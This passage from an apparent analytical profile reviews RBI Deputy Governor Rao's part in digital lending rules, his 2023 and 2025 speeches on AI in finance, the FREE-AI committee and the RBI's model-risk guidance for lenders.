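The RBI addressed some of this uncertainty in published answers, explaining that the principle was to keep service providers from handling money that moves between lender and borrower. A company that only processes payments therefore falls outside the rules, but one that also acts as a service provider has to follow them. This gives companies a usable test for payments but does less to resolve the worry about "letter and spirit", since a lender with a new kind of product still has to guess how the RBI will see it.

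The RBI replaced the 2022 guidelines with new directions on digital lending on 8 May 2025, while Rao was still in charge of regulation. That November, it consolidated these directions along with other instructions.

### Who deserves the credit

Rao was in charge of the Department of Regulation when it issued these rules, but his personal role in them is unclear. The RBI publishes votes and personal statements on interest rates, but not on its rules for lenders. Manoranjan Mishra, a Chief General Manager, signed both the NBFC framework and the digital lending guidelines, which do not mention Rao by name.

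The history of these rules also suggests that many people shaped them. The RBI announced its plan for the NBFC framework on 4 December 2020, only eight weeks after Rao became Deputy Governor, so its staff had probably begun the work before he took the post. It published a discussion paper in January 2021 and took public comments before finalizing the framework that October. The digital lending rules began as a working group's recommendations, and the RBI chose which of them to put into effect at once (Reserve Bank of India).

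Rao must have influenced the rules and decisions of his term, since a Deputy Governor can question a draft, send it back or argue for it with the Governor. But outsiders cannot tell whether he proposed a rule, merely accepted it or was following the Governor's wishes, so the rules are weak evidence of what he believed, though they are good evidence of what he was responsible for.

Work on the 2025 consolidation of RBI regulations started in June, when regulation was still Rao's responsibility. The RBI published the drafts on 10 October, two days after he left (Reserve Bank of India's *Consolidation of Regulations* (2025)). But Murmu, who presented the consolidation to the press, credited Governor Sanjay Malhotra, who had wanted it done to a tight deadline. BasisPoint Insight's *A Leaner Rulebook Begins Malhotra’s RBI Legacy* also credited Malhotra in its headline.

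In the report on his review, Rao thanked 30 people by name, including his executive assistant, Pradeep Kumar, who had gone through every draft and helped finalize the report.

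## Speeches on artificial intelligence in finance

Rao gave a speech on artificial intelligence (AI) in December 2023 and thanked three people for their input, including Pradeep Kumar, who is probably the same assistant. He gave a second speech on AI in September 2025, three weeks before he left office, and thanked two other people for their help.

Because Rao had this help and spoke as a Deputy Governor, the speeches are good evidence of his public position but weaker evidence of his private views. They also had no legal force.

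### Generative AI, jobs and incomes

Rao gave the first speech remotely, to the annual conference of the Indian Economic Association in Delhi on 22 December 2023. The text, *Innovations in Banking* (2024), opens with a history of Indian banking and the RBI's work on digital payments, then turns to AI. Rao told the economists that he was "no expert on technology" and would discuss only its effects on the economy and on finance.

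Rao divided AI into traditional and generative systems. Traditional AI does a set task, such as predicting from past data whether a borrower will repay. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or artificial data. He added that people credited generative AI with general intelligence comparable to a human's. This was a loose description, because a system can produce text without matching human intelligence, and the systems of 2023 fell well short of it.

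Rao said banks were mostly using AI for back-office work, though some also used it to spot money laundering and a few to make lending decisions. He called the estimates of its economic benefits large but very uncertain. Most research implied that labour productivity at early-adopting firms grew two to three percentage points a year faster. Goldman Sachs had estimated that generative AI could add about seven percentage points to global GDP over ten years.

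Rao presented both sides of the debate over AI's effect on jobs and incomes without choosing between them. Supporters expected higher incomes and less repetitive work, while sceptics expected unemployment and warned that moving workers into new jobs could be painful even if everyone gained in the end. He noted that people in India had the same worry about the country's IT industry, and thought the debate was unlikely to end soon.

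Near the end of the speech, Rao said that emerging economies might benefit less from AI than rich ones because more of their people work in farming and construction, where AI has fewer uses. He did not mention that this could also protect those workers from losing their jobs to AI.

### The black box and the refused loan

Rao's most developed argument in the 2023 speech was that many AI models are a "black box" that auditors and supervisors struggle to decode, because the models learn their rules from data and can keep revising them. Traditional financial models mostly follow explicit rules with fixed settings.

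Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because its traditional scorecard requires 600 points and she has 585, after losing 25 for a late payment last year. The bank can explain this to her, and an auditor can redo the sum a year later. If the bank instead used an AI model that weighs several hundred details of her spending, the bank might be unable to give a reason that she or a supervisor could follow. If the model had also revised itself every week since, the auditor would be testing a different model from the one used to assess her.

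Rao treated the weekly revisions and the opacity of complex models as one problem, but they need different remedies. A bank can deal with the revisions by keeping a dated copy of each version and the data it used. This doesn't make any version easier to understand, and a complex model can be opaque even if it never changes.

He also warned that AI inherits the errors and biases in its data. He said that people are biased too, but that institutions have checks on human decisions. A model may infer facts that the bank never gave it, such as a customer's gender from purchases or ethnicity from location, so deleting gender from the application form is not enough to prevent discrimination. Other dangers he listed were tampering with training data, hidden instructions that manipulate a language model, and "hallucinations", meaning false answers with no basis in the data.

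Rao mainly recommended governing an AI system throughout its life, from data collection through training to continuous evaluation, with regular audits. He also recommended human oversight, especially for complex or ambiguous cases. With such oversight, an employee would review a borderline application before the bank refused it.

Rao then offered ten points that lenders "may consider": fairness, transparency, accuracy, consistency, data privacy, explainability, accountability, robustness, monitoring and human oversight. His practical advice included inviting outside checks for discrimination, making clear who is responsible for each model's performance, and testing whether a small change in the inputs upsets the result.

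The list is sensible, but Rao didn't discuss what lenders should do when two of its items, fairness and privacy, conflict. For example, a bank has to know or estimate its customers' ethnicity to find out whether a model discriminates by ethnicity, but privacy might be a reason not to collect that information.

### The 2025 keynote

Rao's second speech, *Balancing Innovation and Prudence* (2025), was the keynote at a banking summit that the television channel CNBC-TV18 held in Mumbai on 16 September 2025. He presented AI mainly as a way to widen access to credit. He said that only about 25% of Indian adults had access to formal credit, citing the credit bureau TransUnion CIBIL.

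He gave three indicators of how far AI had spread:

- Nearly 70% of banks, insurers and other financial firms had a company-wide AI strategy in the 2024 financial year, according to an index from Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body.
- References to AI in banks' annual reports had risen sharply, according to a study in the RBI's own *Bulletin*.
- More than three-quarters of banks used AI chatbots for customer service, according to RBI surveys in 2023 and 2024.

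Rao concluded from the chatbots that AI had become part of decision-making and product design, but his figures don't support that. A firm can have an AI strategy without using AI much, annual reports show what banks choose to discuss, and a chatbot that answers questions about account balances doesn't make decisions. None of the three figures measures how many loans an AI model approves or refuses.

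Rao described nine uses of AI in lending, including faster decisions, forgery checks and early warnings that a borrower is in trouble. The most ambitious was lending to "credit invisibles", people with no formal credit history. A vegetable seller with no payslip or property might have years of digital payments and electricity bills, which could be used in a model to predict whether she would repay.

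Rao's 2025 recommendation that lenders use alternative data, such as payment records, is in tension with his 2023 warning that data such as shopping history and location can reveal a customer's gender or ethnicity. Payment records can reveal similar information. In 2025 he also warned that biased models could exclude deserving borrowers, but he did not connect this risk to alternative data. He did say that lenders needed customers' consent and had to comply with India's 2023 data protection law.

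He then named eight risks. Three of them concern the financial system as a whole:

- **Dependence on outside firms.** A failure at one cloud or AI supplier could disrupt many lenders at once.
- **Concentration.** A few technology companies supply the models, the computing and often the data. Here he cited the RBI's *Financial Stability Report* of June 2025.
- **Correlated decisions.** Lenders with similar models may all react in the same way. If ten banks' models mark down clothing manufacturers in the same week, the manufacturers run short of cash and some default, which makes the models look right.

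The other five were cyberattacks, opaque models, poor data, copyright infringement, and fraud using generative AI, such as faked voices and documents.

Rao asked banks to adopt a strategy and clear policies for AI, and to invest in methods that give "clear, auditable reasons for loan decisions". He wanted people to remain responsible for decisions, with AI supporting rather than replacing their judgement. He also asked for better data, more research, and co-operation on common terms and benchmarks. He said that a lender working with a financial technology firm remains accountable, a principle already in the digital lending rules.

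He did not explain how human responsibility would fit with the quicker loans he was promoting. Much of the speed is lost if an employee has to study every application, but her review adds little if she approves the model's answers at a glance.

The press mostly reported the cautious side of the speech. Panda (2025) put the warning in the headline, *Benefits of AI should not overshadow prudent risk management*, and did not mention the speech's most concrete news, that the RBI was preparing rules for every kind of model that lenders use.

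### What changed between the speeches

| Subject | December 2023 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biased or poor data | Yes | Yes |
| Black-box models | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks on models | Yes | Yes |
| Jobs and incomes | Yes | No |
| Unequal gains between countries | Yes | No |
| Dominance of a few AI companies | As a threat to competition | As a threat to stability |
| Failures spreading through shared suppliers | No | Yes |
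| Lenders' models reacting alike | No | Yes |
| Copyright | No | Yes |
| Faked voices and documents | No | Yes |

Rao's concerns about individual borrowers hardly changed between the two speeches. In both, he worried that a model might treat a borrower unfairly and that nobody could explain why. His 2025 additions mostly concerned the financial system, where a model that works well for one bank can still cause trouble if every bank uses it. Some of the other differences may be due to the audiences, since economists would expect to hear about jobs and incomes, and bankers about lending.

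Neither speech discusses AI systems that deliberately evade human control, the use of AI to build weapons, or AI's electricity use. Rao came closest to the first topic in 2023, when he said that autonomous decision-making could limit or even eliminate human judgement. He also listed "unexpected behaviour" among the risks, meaning unpredictable outputs, often in situations unlike the training data.

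Those subjects are not closely related to a bank regulator's job, so their absence reveals little about his views. He also left out a risk of personalised lending, which is closer to his work. Rao said in 2025 that AI could tailor credit to each customer's needs and means, and he presented this only as a benefit. But lenders could use the same detailed knowledge of customers to identify borrowers who would accept a higher interest rate than they need to pay. He mentioned mis-selling only as a risk of partnerships with financial technology firms.

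### The committee on responsible AI

The RBI set up a committee on AI in finance on 26 December 2024, a year after Rao's first speech, and released the committee's report on 13 August 2025, according to the RBI's *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework for Responsible and Ethical* (2025). The committee is usually called FREE-AI, after the Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence.

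Pushpak Bhattacharya, a professor at the engineering institute IIT Bombay, chaired the committee, according to Law.asia's *RBI issues FREE-AI framework as roadmap for finance sector*. Within the RBI, such a committee would naturally fall under the Fintech Department, which was never among Rao's departments. T. Rabi Sankar was in charge of that department by May 2025, according to the Reserve Bank of India's list of portfolios, so he is more likely than Rao to have overseen the work.

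The report contains seven principles and 26 recommendations, according to Outlook Money's *RBI panel proposes ethical AI framework for financial sector*. Its proposals include AI policies approved by each firm's board, audits, consumer protection specific to AI, and support for Indian-made models, according to Law.asia. The report made recommendations to the RBI and the industry but set no rules. Rao cited it in his keynote a month later to support the model rules his department was preparing.

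### From credit models to all models

Those rules began with a draft that the RBI published on 5 August 2024, when Rao was in charge of regulation. It covered the models that lenders use to assess and price loans. A lender's board would have to approve a policy on models, and the board's risk committee would have to approve each credit model and every change to it. Existing models would need checking within six months. According to Lokmat Times, the requirements were to take effect within three months of the RBI issuing the circular. They were still a proposal, as PSU Watch's *RBI proposes regulatory principles for management of model risks in credit* reported.

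The RBI never finalised the draft in that form. In September 2025 Rao announced that the RBI would expand it to cover all models, and that the rules would have to suit lenders of very different sizes. The RBI published the wider draft on 24 June 2026, more than eight months after he left. In its announcement, the RBI (2026) traced the wider draft to both the 2024 draft and the FREE-AI report.

Under the RBI's June draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), lenders should grade their models by risk. Only high-risk models would need approval from the board's risk committee, so a small lender would not have to take every minor model to its board.

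The draft also deals with the woman's refused loan in more detail than either speech. Under the draft, the lender should log each version of a model, keep the model's documentation for at least ten years after retiring it, and limit what a model can update automatically. Models with a large effect on customers should meet a higher standard of explainability, but a lender can still use one that falls short if it adds safeguards, such as more testing and a check on the model's outputs before anyone relies on them. Rao had called explainability "a critical requirement", so the draft is somewhat more permissive than his keynote.

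The draft is also more flexible on human oversight. An employee can take part in each decision or monitor the system and step in when necessary. The lender should also have a way to shut the model down. The RBI told lenders to guard against employees trusting a model too readily or growing tired of checking it, risks Rao had not discussed.

The RBI issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). The guidance kept the grading by risk and the power to override or switch off a model. Lenders are accountable for models they buy from other companies, and should test these themselves even if the seller has already done so. The guidance replaces an October 2002 chapter on credit-risk models. The RBI said it might add further requirements for AI but gave no timetable.
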